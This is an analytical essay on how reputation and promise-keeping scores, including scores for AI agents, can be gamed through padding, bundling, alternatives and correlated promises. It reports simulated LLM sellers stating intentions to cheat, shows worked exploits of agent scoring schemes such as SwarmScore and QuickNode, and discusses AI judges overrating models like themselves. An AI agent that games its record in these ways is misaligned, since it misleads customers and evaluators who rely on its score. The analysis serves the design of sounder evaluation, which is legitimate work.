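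Strict bundles can also raise an agent's score when the evaluator counts every promise equally. Suppose an agent has seven safe undertakings, each with a 99% chance of success, and three risky ones, each with a 30% chance. If it makes ten separate promises, it can expect to keep 78% of them. If it combines the three risky ones into a single promise to do all three, it will almost certainly break that promise, but this adds only one failure to its record instead of the usual two or three. The expected fraction of promises kept rises to 87%.

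### Promises with an "or"

An agent can also widen the test by offering alternatives. If it promises to deliver either of two features, each with an independent 30% chance, it fails only when both fail. The chance of keeping the promise is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51

If someone promises to deliver at least one of two options, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the promise has a 51% chance of being kept. Scoring it as a 30% chance would give 1.74 bits of credit, but it should get only 0.97 bits. A third option raises the chance of keeping the promise to 66%, and ten options raise it to 97%.

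The gain depends on how the options relate. If both features need the same missing component, the second option adds nothing and the chance stays at 30%. If the two can't both succeed, the chance rises to 60%. An agent looking for easy credit would therefore choose alternatives that succeed in opposite circumstances, such as cutting a client's costs if demand falls or raising its sales if demand grows.

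Promising alternatives can also be sensible. A customer who needs a working payment page by Friday may not care which supplier's software the agent uses, and an agent free to choose is more likely to deliver. The Finnish pledge to hire 1,000 new doctors or nurses, which divided the coders who tried to classify it, gave the party similar freedom. But a clinic short of doctors would have reason to object if all 1,000 were nurses.

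### Feedback for a penny

The best-known market evidence on padding comes from the auction site eBay in the mid-2000s. Buyers and sellers rated each other after every sale, and a one-cent sale could earn the same rating as one for thousands of dollars. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied the resulting trade in ratings in a 2006 article. The university's account, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), gives their main figures.

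Between June and December 2005, Brown and Morgan found 526 sellers who had posted 6,526 listings that seemed to have no purpose except to produce feedback. Of these, 5,127 sold. More than 80% offered immediate purchase for one cent. eBay charged 30 cents in fees for such a listing, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale. In a follow-up count in spring 2006, they found another 398 listings in about five weeks. Brown and Morgan also bought a one-cent "Positive Feedback Ebook" from each of three sellers. It advised readers to buy 100 nearly free items to collect 100 points of feedback within days.

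One seller may have built up his feedback rating to help him sell land. He posted 304 feedback offers in June 2005, at a net loss of $87.64, and reached a rating of 598. He then listed several plots of undeveloped land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. His record had been 100% positive until then, but none of the land sales brought him positive feedback.

The sellers of these e-books presumably kept their promises, so this was padding rather than forgery. The study shows that many people were willing to pay for extra ratings, but not how many went on to cheat. Even the land seller's missing praise doesn't prove that he cheated. Padding may also attract good sellers. Cabral and Hortaçsu, in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, model eBay's system and conclude that better sellers gain more from building up favourable feedback through purchases before they sell. If so, a padded record could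 be a weak sign of quality.

In more recent work on eBay, *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to the site's data and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This suggests that honest ratings can show buyers what a seller is usually like, but they are less useful for detecting a seller who behaves well on small sales because he intends to cheat on a large one.

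### Cheating agents in simulated markets

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested that strategy in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third used the strategy. There were 1,000 products, most of them cheap, and all sellers charged the same price for the same product. Buyers paid in advance and discovered only 14 days later whether a seller had cheated them. They always reported their experiences truthfully, which gave the trust systems the best possible conditions.

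The strategic sellers delivered on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. Kerr and Cohen call the weakness these sellers exploited "value imbalance". The table gives the average cheating seller's profit over the second half of a 1,000-day run, as a percentage of an honest seller's.

| Trust system | Random cheating | Honest on small sales, cheating on large ones |
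|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 146% |
| Beta Reputation System | 63% | 126% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 35% |

Three of these systems made random cheating unprofitable but failed against sellers who chose when to cheat. The Beta Reputation System is the closest to a simple promise score, since it estimates honesty from counts of honest and dishonest sales, regardless of each sale's value. Strategic sellers sold 20% less than honest ones under this system but earned 26% more. TRAVOS uses similar counts but did worse. Kerr and Cohen suggest this is because its buyers rely on their own experience once they have enough, so they miss other buyers' warnings when a seller begins to cheat.

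Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen had designed themselves, resisted the strategy because it scales trust to the value of a sale. A seller needs enough trust units to cover each sale, gains more units by delivering and loses the committed ones by cheating. But the system has a weakness that resembles padding. A seller with steady business accumulates more units than it needs, so it can lose the surplus by cheating and still cover its usual sales. Basic Trunits also failed badly against other attacks. Sellers who offered the same goods through many accounts earned more than five times an honest seller's profit, although they delivered every order.

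Kerr and Cohen report one example run per system, though they say results varied little between runs. They chose the cheaters' settings without tuning them, and their market contained far more cheaters than most real markets. The results show that padding can defeat systems of this kind, but not how often it would be profitable in a real market.

Sellers can exploit differences in product category as well as price. *ReputationPro* (2013) points out that a seller's record in one category can mislead buyers in another.

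*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. The answers indicated an intention to exploit value imbalance in about 23% of cases, compared with 100% for cheating just before the market closed.

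The lower figure is weak evidence about how tempting padding is. Buyers had so much money that every item sold regardless of the seller's ratings, so a good reputation gave sellers no advantage. The market also had only two kinds of product, priced at $3 and $8, which left little room to build trust on small sales and exploit it on large ones. Lei and colleagues measured stated intentions here, and testing whether models act on them would require a market with scarce demand and a wider range of prices.

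### Do scores for AI agents weigh jobs by size or difficulty?

Padding has become much cheaper since 2005. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 66 million payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically, and the median payment was one cent. Several scores published for AI agents count such small jobs equally with large ones, so they have the same weakness as eBay's old feedback system.

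Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V1*, proposes a score from 0 to 1,000 based on an agent's last 90 days. Up to 600 points come from paid jobs:

600 × (fraction of jobs settled successfully) × min(1, number of jobs/50)

The other 400 points come from browser tasks by the same method, with the volume factor reaching its maximum at 100 tasks. The score does not depend on price or difficulty. An agent that has completed six of ten paid jobs gets 72 points from the first formula. If it also completes forty trivial jobs, it gets 552, because the padding raises both its success rate and its volume factor.

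The score also affects how much of a payment a marketplace using it holds in escrow until the agent delivers. The marketplace releases the rest upfront. A score of 1,000 reduces the share held back from 100% to 25%, whatever the size of the job. An agent could reach that score with 50 paid jobs at one cent each and 100 easy browser tasks. On a $100,000 contract, the marketplace would then release $75,000 before delivery.

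Stone lists inflating volume with low-value transactions and "cherry-picking easy tasks" among the known attacks. He refers readers to Section 15 for a full treatment, but that section contains only a notice that the document requires no registry entries. The draft has no official standing so far. Stone submitted the first version as an individual in March 2026. The September revision did not change the formula.

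A second draft, *SwarmScore V2 Canary* (Stone, 2026), adds a rough measure of task size. An agent can gain 150 points for handling long tasks, judged by the average number of steps in its browser sessions. As written, the formula gives nothing for an average below ten steps and the full 150 points at ten. (The draft's sample record shows 112 points, which the formula can't produce.) This discourages padding a record with short, trivial sessions, because they would lower the average, but a long session can still be easy. A transaction of $5,000 or more triggers compulsory safety tests but counts as only one job in the score.

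ERC-8004, a more widely used system, is a standard for registering AI agents and recording feedback about them on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) leaves the calculation of scores to outside services and makes proof of payment optional. QuickNode, a blockchain infrastructure company, offers one such service. In its *Reputation formula (v1.3)*, half of the composite score is a plain average of clients' ratings. The rest depends on independent validation, how many different clients left feedback, and how much of it they later withdrew. The formula does not account for a job's size or difficulty.

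QuickNode has added filters against fake feedback, and one of them can score a padded agent above an agent that kept every promise. If an agent has at least 20 ratings and they hardly vary, the formula divides their average by four, on the theory that real clients disagree more. Suppose clients give 100 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one. An agent that kept all 50 of its promises then gets a feedback score of 25. The padded agent, which kept 46 of 50, gets 92 because its ratings vary enough to avoid the reduction.

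Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied more than 150,000 ERC-8004 feedback records on three networks. Their formula for the number of perfect ratings needed to lift an average to a given level is the padding formula above, with ratings in place of kept promises. On each network, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach 90 out of 100. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base, the cheapest of the three. The cost on Base is roughly a hundredth of what eBay's penny sellers lost per sale.

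Much of this feedback may not reflect any work. Xiong and colleagues found that about 99% of records on Ethereum and Base, and practically all on BNB Smart Chain, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Padding requires an agent to keep its trivial promises, but here someone can invent the praise. Requiring proof of payment would make that harder, though agents could still pad their scores with real one-cent jobs.

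Ramji and colleagues weight transactions by dollar value. Their system rates a provider for a particular buyer by following payments through other buyers who use the same providers. They estimate that manipulating a buyer's ratings would cost about 20% of what that buyer has spent, compared with 0.9% for a method that counts shared customers. But the system uses only payments, so it has no direct record of whether a provider did the work.

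| Score | Main ingredient | Weight for size | Weight for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, SwarmScore V1 | Success rate and number of jobs | None | None |
| Stone, SwarmScore V2 | The same, plus safety, identity and task length | Average steps per session | None |
| QuickNode | Average client rating | None | None |
| Ramji and colleagues | Payments by related buyers | Dollars paid | None |

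Weighting promises by their dollar value would work well against the simplest padding. If the ten original jobs were worth $1,000 each, adding forty one-cent jobs would leave the agent's weighted fraction at 60%. Dollar weights also make splitting harmless when the prices of the parts add up to the price of the whole. But price is a poor guide to difficulty, so a large, routine order can earn more credit than a small job that most agents fail. Promises to colleagues usually have no price to use as a weight.

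*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) lets a rater weight a rating by the strength of the evidence, for example 1.0 after using a service and 0.5 after only inspecting it. *AgentReputation* (2026) describes an agent that has completed 92% of 500 debugging jobs. A single-number score would probably rank it above a specialist with fewer jobs for a security audit, so the proposal keeps separate records for different kinds of work. That would stop an agent from padding its security record with debugging jobs, although it could still pad it with easy audits.

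*AgentValve* (2026) points out that a global score also does not limit how much a buyer risks by relying on it. An agent can therefore earn its reputation on one-cent jobs and use it to win a contract of any size.

### When bundling disciplines an agent

Bundling can work in the promisee's favour if the promisee sets the terms. Jean Tirole's textbook *The Theory of Corporate Finance* (2006) explains how a borrower with several projects can use the income from one to back another, which is called cross-pledging. The lender rewards the borrower only if all the projects succeed, which makes it cheaper to motivate careful work.

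A small calculation shows how this could apply to promises. An agent keeps a promise with chance 0.9 if it works carefully and 0.6 if it doesn't, and careless work saves it $30 of effort. The customer can't observe the effort, so it offers a bonus for success. For one job the bonus must be at least

30 / (0.9 − 0.6) = $100

and the customer expects to pay $90. Two separate jobs cost it $180 in expected bonuses.

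Now suppose the customer pays one bonus, and only if the agent keeps both promises. If the outcomes are independent, careful work on both succeeds with chance 0.81, and careless work on both with chance 0.36. The bonus has to make up for $60 of saved effort, so it must be at least

60 / (0.81 − 0.36) = $133

The bonus has an expected cost of 0.81 × $133, or $108, which saves the customer 40%. The agent also can't gain by neglecting just one job, since that would save $30 of effort but lower its expected bonus by $36.

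The saving depends on requiring both promises. If the customer paid the bonus whenever the agent kept at least one, an agent who worked carefully on both jobs would earn it 99% of the time, and neglecting one job would lower that only to 96%. The customer would have to offer $1,000 to make the second job worth the effort. A bundle that allows one failure is therefore far worse than separate bonuses in this example, for the same reason that the customer learned so little about the hard clause from the nine-out-of-ten release promise.

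Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein reach a related result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) for people who face many similar decisions and may misreport their preferences. If each person must report every preference about as often as it is expected to occur, lying about one decision uses up a report they need for another. As the number of independent decisions grows, the outcome approaches what honest reports would produce.

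For example, an agent that can ask for a deadline extension on any job has a reason to ask every time. If about a fifth of its jobs need one, the customer can allow twenty extensions per hundred jobs and let the agent choose where to use them. The agent then does best by saving them for the jobs that need them most.

Both results come from theories of contracts and collective decisions, where someone other than the agent designs the link. They carry over to strict bundles that a customer or evaluator imposes, but not to cases where the agent chooses its own bundle and pass mark.

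Both also depend on the outcomes being at least partly independent. If a single supplier's failure delays all hundred jobs, the agent needs either a hundred extensions or none, and an allowance of twenty fits neither case. In the bonus example, suppose the same luck decides both jobs half the time, and their outcomes are otherwise independent. The expected cost of the joint bonus then rises from $108 to $137. If the same luck always decides both, it rises to $180, the same as for two separate bonuses.

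## Correlated promises: one success counted many times

Linking two jobs saves a customer less when both outcomes depend on the same chance event. But this dependence can benefit an agent whose evaluator adds up its promises. The evaluator counts each kept promise as a separate achievement, so the agent can get credit several times for one event.

### The same expected score for less work

Correlation alone doesn't change the expected score, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the parts depend on each other. If ten promises each have a benchmark chance of 10%, each is worth 3.32 bits if kept under log weights, so a typical agent expects 0.33 bits per promise and 3.32 bits in total. The table compares ten unrelated promises with ten that all depend on the repair of one server.

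| | Ten unrelated promises | Ten promises about one server |
|---|---|---|
| Expected credit | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Chance of keeping at least one | 65% | 10% |
| Chance of keeping all ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Results vary more when all ten promises are about the same server, which can help an agent whose reward depends on reaching a threshold. The more general advantage is that one repair fulfills all ten promises, whereas ten unrelated promises take ten pieces of work. An agent that promises the repair to one customer expects 0.33 bits. If it makes the promise to each of ten customers who use the server, it expects 3.32 bits for the same repair.

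Penalties for broken promises remove this gain for a typical agent, whose expected score is then zero however many promises it makes. An agent that is better than typical at this one task still gains from making more promises. If its chance of repairing the server is 20%, it expects 0.37 bits from one promise and 3.7 from ten, which is the same expected score as an agent with that advantage in ten different kinds of work.

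Inside information has a similar effect. An agent that learns early that the repair has worked can promise it to ten more customers while the benchmark is still 10%, and earn 33.2 bits from one piece of news.

### Measuring the excess

Adding log credits is correct when outcomes are independent. Parry (2016), in *Extensive scoring rules*, calls a scoring rule "extensive" if the score for independent outcomes is the sum of the separate scores. He notes that independence is often implausible, for example when someone measures the same thing repeatedly over time.

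Excess credit puts a number on the error. For promises with benchmark chances b₁ to bₙ, an additive score under log weights gives an agent that keeps them all

log₂[1 / (b₁·b₂·…·bₙ)]

A typical agent keeps the whole set with chance P(all kept), so the set deserves only log₂[1/P(all kept)]. Subtracting the second from the first gives

excess credit = log₂[P(all kept) / (b₁·b₂·…·bₙ)]

For independent promises the two chances are equal and the excess is zero. For the ten promises about the server, the additive score is 33.2 bits and the warranted credit is 3.32 bits, so the excess is 29.9 bits.

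Partial correlation also creates excess credit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to find how often two AI models make the same error. Applied to two promises with correlation r, it becomes

P(both kept) = b₁b₂ + r·√[b₁(1 − b₁)·b₂(1 − b₂)]

With a correlation of 0.3, the credits for keeping two equally hard promises are as follows.

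| Benchmark chance of each | Bits from adding | Bits warranted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 6.64 | 4.76 | 1.89 |

The same correlation therefore does far more damage among hard promises, which are the ones that difficulty weights reward most.

Information theorists have met this quantity before. *Multivariate Pointwise Information-Driven Data Sampling and Visualization* (2019) traces it to Tim Van de Cruys, who called it specific correlation. Its average over all possible outcomes is the total correlation, which Watanabe introduced in 1960. In that average a broken promise counts as an event in its own right, worth log₂[1/(1 − b)] bits. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) gives an equivalent form:

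total correlation = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Here H is entropy, the average information in an outcome, measured in bits. A promise with a 10% chance of being kept has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Ten independent promises like this would have 4.69 bits, but the ten about the server have only 0.47 bits together, because any one outcome determines the other nine. Their total correlation is the difference, 4.22 bits.

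This average is positive because correlation lowers the credit that the outcomes deserve while leaving the expected additive credit unchanged. Total correlation is never negative, so an evaluator could use it to flag a set of promises as dependent before any results are in, but it doesn't show which way the dependence will distort a particular record.

### The migration priced from scratch

The software migration combines splitting and correlation. An evaluator who handles each promise separately might score the steps using their chances at the start (0.8, 0.4 and 0.1) instead of their conditional chances.

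| Promise | Bits, given earlier steps | Bits, priced from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the data | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Switch the staff over | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Shut down the old system | 2.00 | 3.32 |
| Total | 3.32 | 4.97 |

An agent that completes the migration now earns 4.97 bits for an achievement worth 3.32. The score for shutting down the old system already includes the difficulty of copying the data and switching the staff, so adding the three scores counts the difficulty of copying three times and the difficulty of switching twice.

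Log weights no longer make splitting neutral. If the agent divides the migration into n equally hard steps and the evaluator weights each one without assuming the earlier steps are complete, completing them all earns (n + 1)/2 times the correct credit. Ten steps earn 18.3 bits and a hundred earn 168, and the total grows without limit as n increases.

Penalties for failure need to use the same chances as rewards for success. If an evaluator scores each step using its chance of success at the start of the project, and counts unreached steps as broken promises, a typical agent has an expected score of zero. If the evaluator leaves unreached steps out of the score but still uses those initial chances, a typical agent gains about 0.40 bits per project just by splitting it into steps.

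The same double counting can happen without any steps. An agent might promise that a web page will load within three seconds, within two and within one, with chances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. A page that loads in 0.9 seconds keeps all three promises and earns 4.97 bits, even though keeping the one-second promise guarantees keeping the other two.

### Dependent promises as evidence

Correlation also undermines the likelihood-ratio argument for adding promises. In the earlier example, ten independent successes multiplied the odds of reliability by 1,024. If all ten promises depend on one event, a reliable agent keeps them all 90% of the time and an unreliable one 45%. An evaluator who starts at even odds should therefore move only to 2 to 1 after seeing all ten kept.

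Partial dependence does almost as much damage. Suppose one event decides all ten promises half the time, and otherwise they are independent. A reliable agent then keeps all ten with chance

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.624

and an unreliable one with chance 0.225. The odds should end at about 2.8 to 1, because a single lucky event explains a perfect record much better than ten separate pieces of luck would.

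The error can also hurt an agent. If one accident breaks ten promises, an evaluator who adds up the penalties subtracts 24.6 bits when the accident warrants 2.46.

An evaluator can't correct for this by examining the results more closely. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a version of this for reports. When two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time, the reader should be 84.5% confident in them if they are independent, but only 70% confident if the second is a copy of the first. The reports' content and accuracy are the same in both cases, so no fixed rule that uses only those can be right in both. A record of kept promises has the same limitation unless it also shows what each promise depended on.

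Bara tested the effect of ignoring dependence by having a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. With one report per company, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true figure 94% of the time. When the model read the same memo 32 times and the calculation treated the answers as independent, the interval became so narrow that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. With sixteen reports from sixteen different memos, the interval contained the true figure 93% of the time. The experiment concerned estimates rather than promises, but an additive promise score has the same flaw because it treats the number of reports as the amount of evidence.

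### The effective number of promises

Survey statisticians have long corrected for overlapping evidence by calculating an effective sample size. The average of n independent outcomes, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance becomes

(v/n)·[1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent outcomes would have, namely

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

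Fifty promises with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 therefore carry the weight of about three.

| Pairwise correlation | 10 promises | 50 promises | 1,000 promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number of promises never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand promises give the evaluator hardly more information than ten. Even a correlation of 0.01, which an evaluator would struggle to detect, limits any record to the information in a hundred independent promises.

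The formula gives the exact variance of an average. Bara shows that it also measures evidence exactly when errors are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation. Promises have yes-or-no outcomes, so the formula only approximates the evidence they provide. In the example where one event decides all ten promises half the time, r is 0.5 and the effective number of promises is 1.8. Doubling the odds 1.8 times gives 3.5 to 1, somewhat above the correct 2.8 to 1.

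Pairwise correlations can also miss dependence entirely. Suppose an agent makes three promises, each with an even chance of being kept, and always keeps either one or all three. Any two of the promises are independent, so r is zero and the effective number is three. But the agent keeps all three a quarter of the time rather than an eighth, so when it does, it gets one bit too much credit.

A similar gap appears in real data. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, although a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The observed figure is based on only 17 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. But an evaluator who uses the average correlation to estimate how often everything succeeds or fails together may get too low an answer.

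### Promises that can't all succeed

Some promises are negatively correlated, so keeping one makes it harder or impossible to keep another. A landlord with one free flat might promise it to each of ten applicants and keep exactly one of those promises. An evaluator who assesses each promise separately gives it a 10% chance of being kept, so under log weights without charges the landlord earns 3.32 bits every time.

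Ten independent promises with the same chances would have the same expected credit, but they would earn nothing in 35% of cases. The landlord earns the same credit every time. An evaluator might mistake this consistency for skill, although any landlord who lets the flat to one of the applicants gets the same result. With the matching charges, the nine broken promises subtract 3.32 bits and the score is always zero.

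The fraction of promises kept is easier to game. A landlord with nine flats who promises one to each of ten applicants will always have a record of 90%. This record doesn't measure reliability, since every landlord who fills the flats scores the same. The effective-number formula fails here because the pairwise correlation is −1/9, which makes the denominator zero and the effective number infinite. The average is perfectly predictable, but only because the number of flats fixes it.

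An additive score can also give too little credit when promises are negatively correlated. Suppose two jobs are due on the same afternoon, and a typical agent finishes each one half the time but finishes both only 10% of the time. An agent that finishes both earns 2 bits from an additive score but deserves 3.32. If such conflicts are common, agents have more reason to look for promises they can keep with a single effort than to attempt both jobs.

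### Where common causes hide

It is easy to see that the ten customers are waiting for one server if the promises mention it. Other shared causes don't appear in the wording. Promises about different products may depend on the same parts supplier, and promises by different firms may depend on the same cloud host or payment service. Several AI agents with different names may run on the same underlying model.

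The last case matters to anyone who hires agents as backups for each other. Suppose three agents each keep 90% of their promises. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand jobs. If one shared fault causes all their failures, they fail together once in ten jobs. Their individual scores are the same in both cases.

Records of suppliers and tools help, but they can't rule out a shared cause. Bara points out that two reports with separate listed sources may still depend on something nobody recorded, and that people who benefit from appearing independent can leave sources out. An agent whose score rises with every promise has an incentive to do so. Giving credit for each promise conditional on the others would still require someone to identify the dependence first.

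### How often AI systems fail together

An AI agent can itself cause correlated failures, because one misunderstanding may spoil everything it does on a task. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports conflicted with the evidence. Each task had several required checks. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks overall and passed every check on 28.7% of the tasks. If its checks had been independent, it would have passed every check on only 13.8% of the tasks. All 15 models passed every check on more tasks than they would have if their checks had been independent.

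If each check were a promise scored against GPT-6 Astra's own pass rates, a completed task would earn roughly log₂(1/0.138), or 2.86 bits, based on the 13.8% completion rate expected under independence. Astra completed 28.7% of tasks, so the deserved credit is log₂(1/0.287), or 1.80 bits, and the excess is about 1.06 bits. For Kimi K3, which completed 21.8% of tasks, compared with 6.5% under independence, the excess is about 1.75 bits.

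Part of this excess comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. An easy task makes all its checks easier, so the checks appear correlated even if the model's failures are unrelated. When Lai and colleagues compared tasks of similar difficulty, GPT-6 Astra's failures clustered clearly only in the easiest third of tasks, while Claude Opus 5's still clustered in the easiest two thirds. An evaluator who set a separate benchmark for each task would therefore avoid only some of the excess credit.

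*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports the experiment closest to promise-keeping. In each of 18,000 retail and financial tasks, one agent did some work and handed it to a second. Ordinary code then checked whether each agent had met a contract with rules on, for example, order totals, refunds and transaction limits. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran on the same small Mistral model. The first agent failed 39.4% of these tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed in 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed in 36.3%.

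If each contract were a promise, an additive score would give the second agent 0.67 bits for keeping its contract. But when the first agent kept its contract, the second did too 98.6% of the time, so the second agent's success should add only 0.02 bits.

Some of these joint failures could have happened because the first agent handed over bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents never saw each other's output, and two copies of the same model still both failed on 83–85% of the tasks where either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced the dependence between failures. Choosing that model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further.

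Other studies gave several models the same questions and measured how far their errors coincided. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other datasets, the equivalent number of independent judges was 2.35 and 2.48.

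Forecasts may be even more correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 after removing the questions where this was suspected.

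Gorbett and colleagues tested whether mixing model families helps. They used 15 open-weight models to judge true and false statements, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one reading method, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within one (9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher across families, because accuracy also affects how often two models fail together.

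The effective numbers in the table apply the formula to the correlations from these studies.

| Study | Systems compared | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Two copies of one model | 0.92 | 1.04 of 2 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Two models from different companies | 0.82 | 1.10 of 2 |
| Spiro | Three models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
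| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Two models from different families | 0.26 | 1.6 of 2 |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the rows can't be used to rank the pairings. The figures are also probably too high for ordinary promise records, because every system in a study faced the same question or task, while an agent's promises usually concern different jobs. The figures are more relevant to a customer who gives several agents the same job as a safeguard.

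Another line of work measures how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models agreed more if they shared a developer or a basic design, and if they were more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among models that failed the same legal question. These percentages show that models share misconceptions, but they don't measure how often models fail at the same time, which is what matters for promises.

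An evaluator can't establish that agents are independent by counting the companies behind them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Comparing the agents' failures on the same sample of tasks would be more reliable, though it requires enough failures to compare.

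The evaluator can also introduce a common cause. If one AI model decides whether each promise was kept, a single blind spot can affect the whole record. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

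Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on determining how prediction-market questions had turned out, a task much like judging whether someone kept a promise. The models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, often because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading. By the effective-number formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

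## Thresholds and rankings: when correlation itself pays

Correlating promises doesn't change how many an agent can expect to keep, but it makes the actual number vary more. Whether that helps the agent depends on how other people use the score. A marketplace may list only agents that have kept at least 90% of their promises, and a customer with a single contract may award it to the top-ranked agent. One more kept promise then matters a lot near the cut-off and hardly at all elsewhere, so the agent has reason to care about the spread of its results as well as their average.

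### Passing a bar

Suppose an agent makes 20 promises and has a 60% chance of keeping each. On average, it will keep 12. If the promises are independent, the number kept has a standard deviation of 2.2. If one event decides them all, the agent keeps either 20 or none, and the standard deviation is 9.8.

The table gives the agent's chance of keeping at least a required number of its 20 promises. In the middle column, one event decides all 20 half the time, and otherwise they are independent.

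| Promises the agent must keep | Independent | Partly dependent | All move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 79% | 60% |
| 10 | 87% | 74% | 60% |
| 12 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 13% | 36% | 60% |
| 18 | 0.36% | 30% | 60% |

With independent promises, the agent reaches a bar of 18 about once in 277 attempts. If the promises succeed or fail together, it reaches the bar 60% of the time. At a bar of 8, independent promises do better, because at least 8 of them almost always succeed. The two chances are about equal at a bar of 12, the agent's average. An agent therefore wants correlation when the bar is above its average and independence when the bar is below it.

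The rule is only approximate when the bar is close to the average. An agent that keeps 95% of its promises keeps an average of 19 out of 20. It reaches a bar of 18 about 92% of the time if the promises are independent and 95% of the time if they are either all kept or all broken, so correlation helps it slightly even though the bar is below its average.

A high threshold can make an agent prefer much worse promises. If an agent makes 20 promises that all depend on one event with a 1% chance, it has a 1% chance of keeping at least 18, almost three times its chance with 20 independent promises that each have a 60% chance of being kept. The promisees can expect 0.2 kept promises in the first case and 12 in the second. Even a little dependence can greatly improve the agent's chance of reaching the threshold. If there is a 10% chance that a single event decides all 20 of the 60% promises, and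 they are otherwise independent, the chance of keeping at least 18 rises from 0.36% to 6.3%.

Weighting promises by difficulty doesn't remove the incentive to correlate them, even with matching penalties for failure. Take ten promises with a benchmark chance of 10%, where each adds 3.32 bits to an agent's score if kept and subtracts 0.37 if broken. A typical agent has an expected score of zero whether or not the promises are correlated. But if a customer hires only agents that score at least 10 bits, the agent has to keep at least four of the ten. It does so 1.3% of the time if the promises are independent, and 10% of the time if they all depend on the repair of one server.

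An agent whose promises are correlated can't improve its chance of passing a low threshold by hiding the correlation. Hiding it helps only if someone relies on the agent before the results are in. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence will estimate the chance of keeping at least 8 promises at 98% instead of 60%, and may advise a customer to pay in advance.

### Coming first

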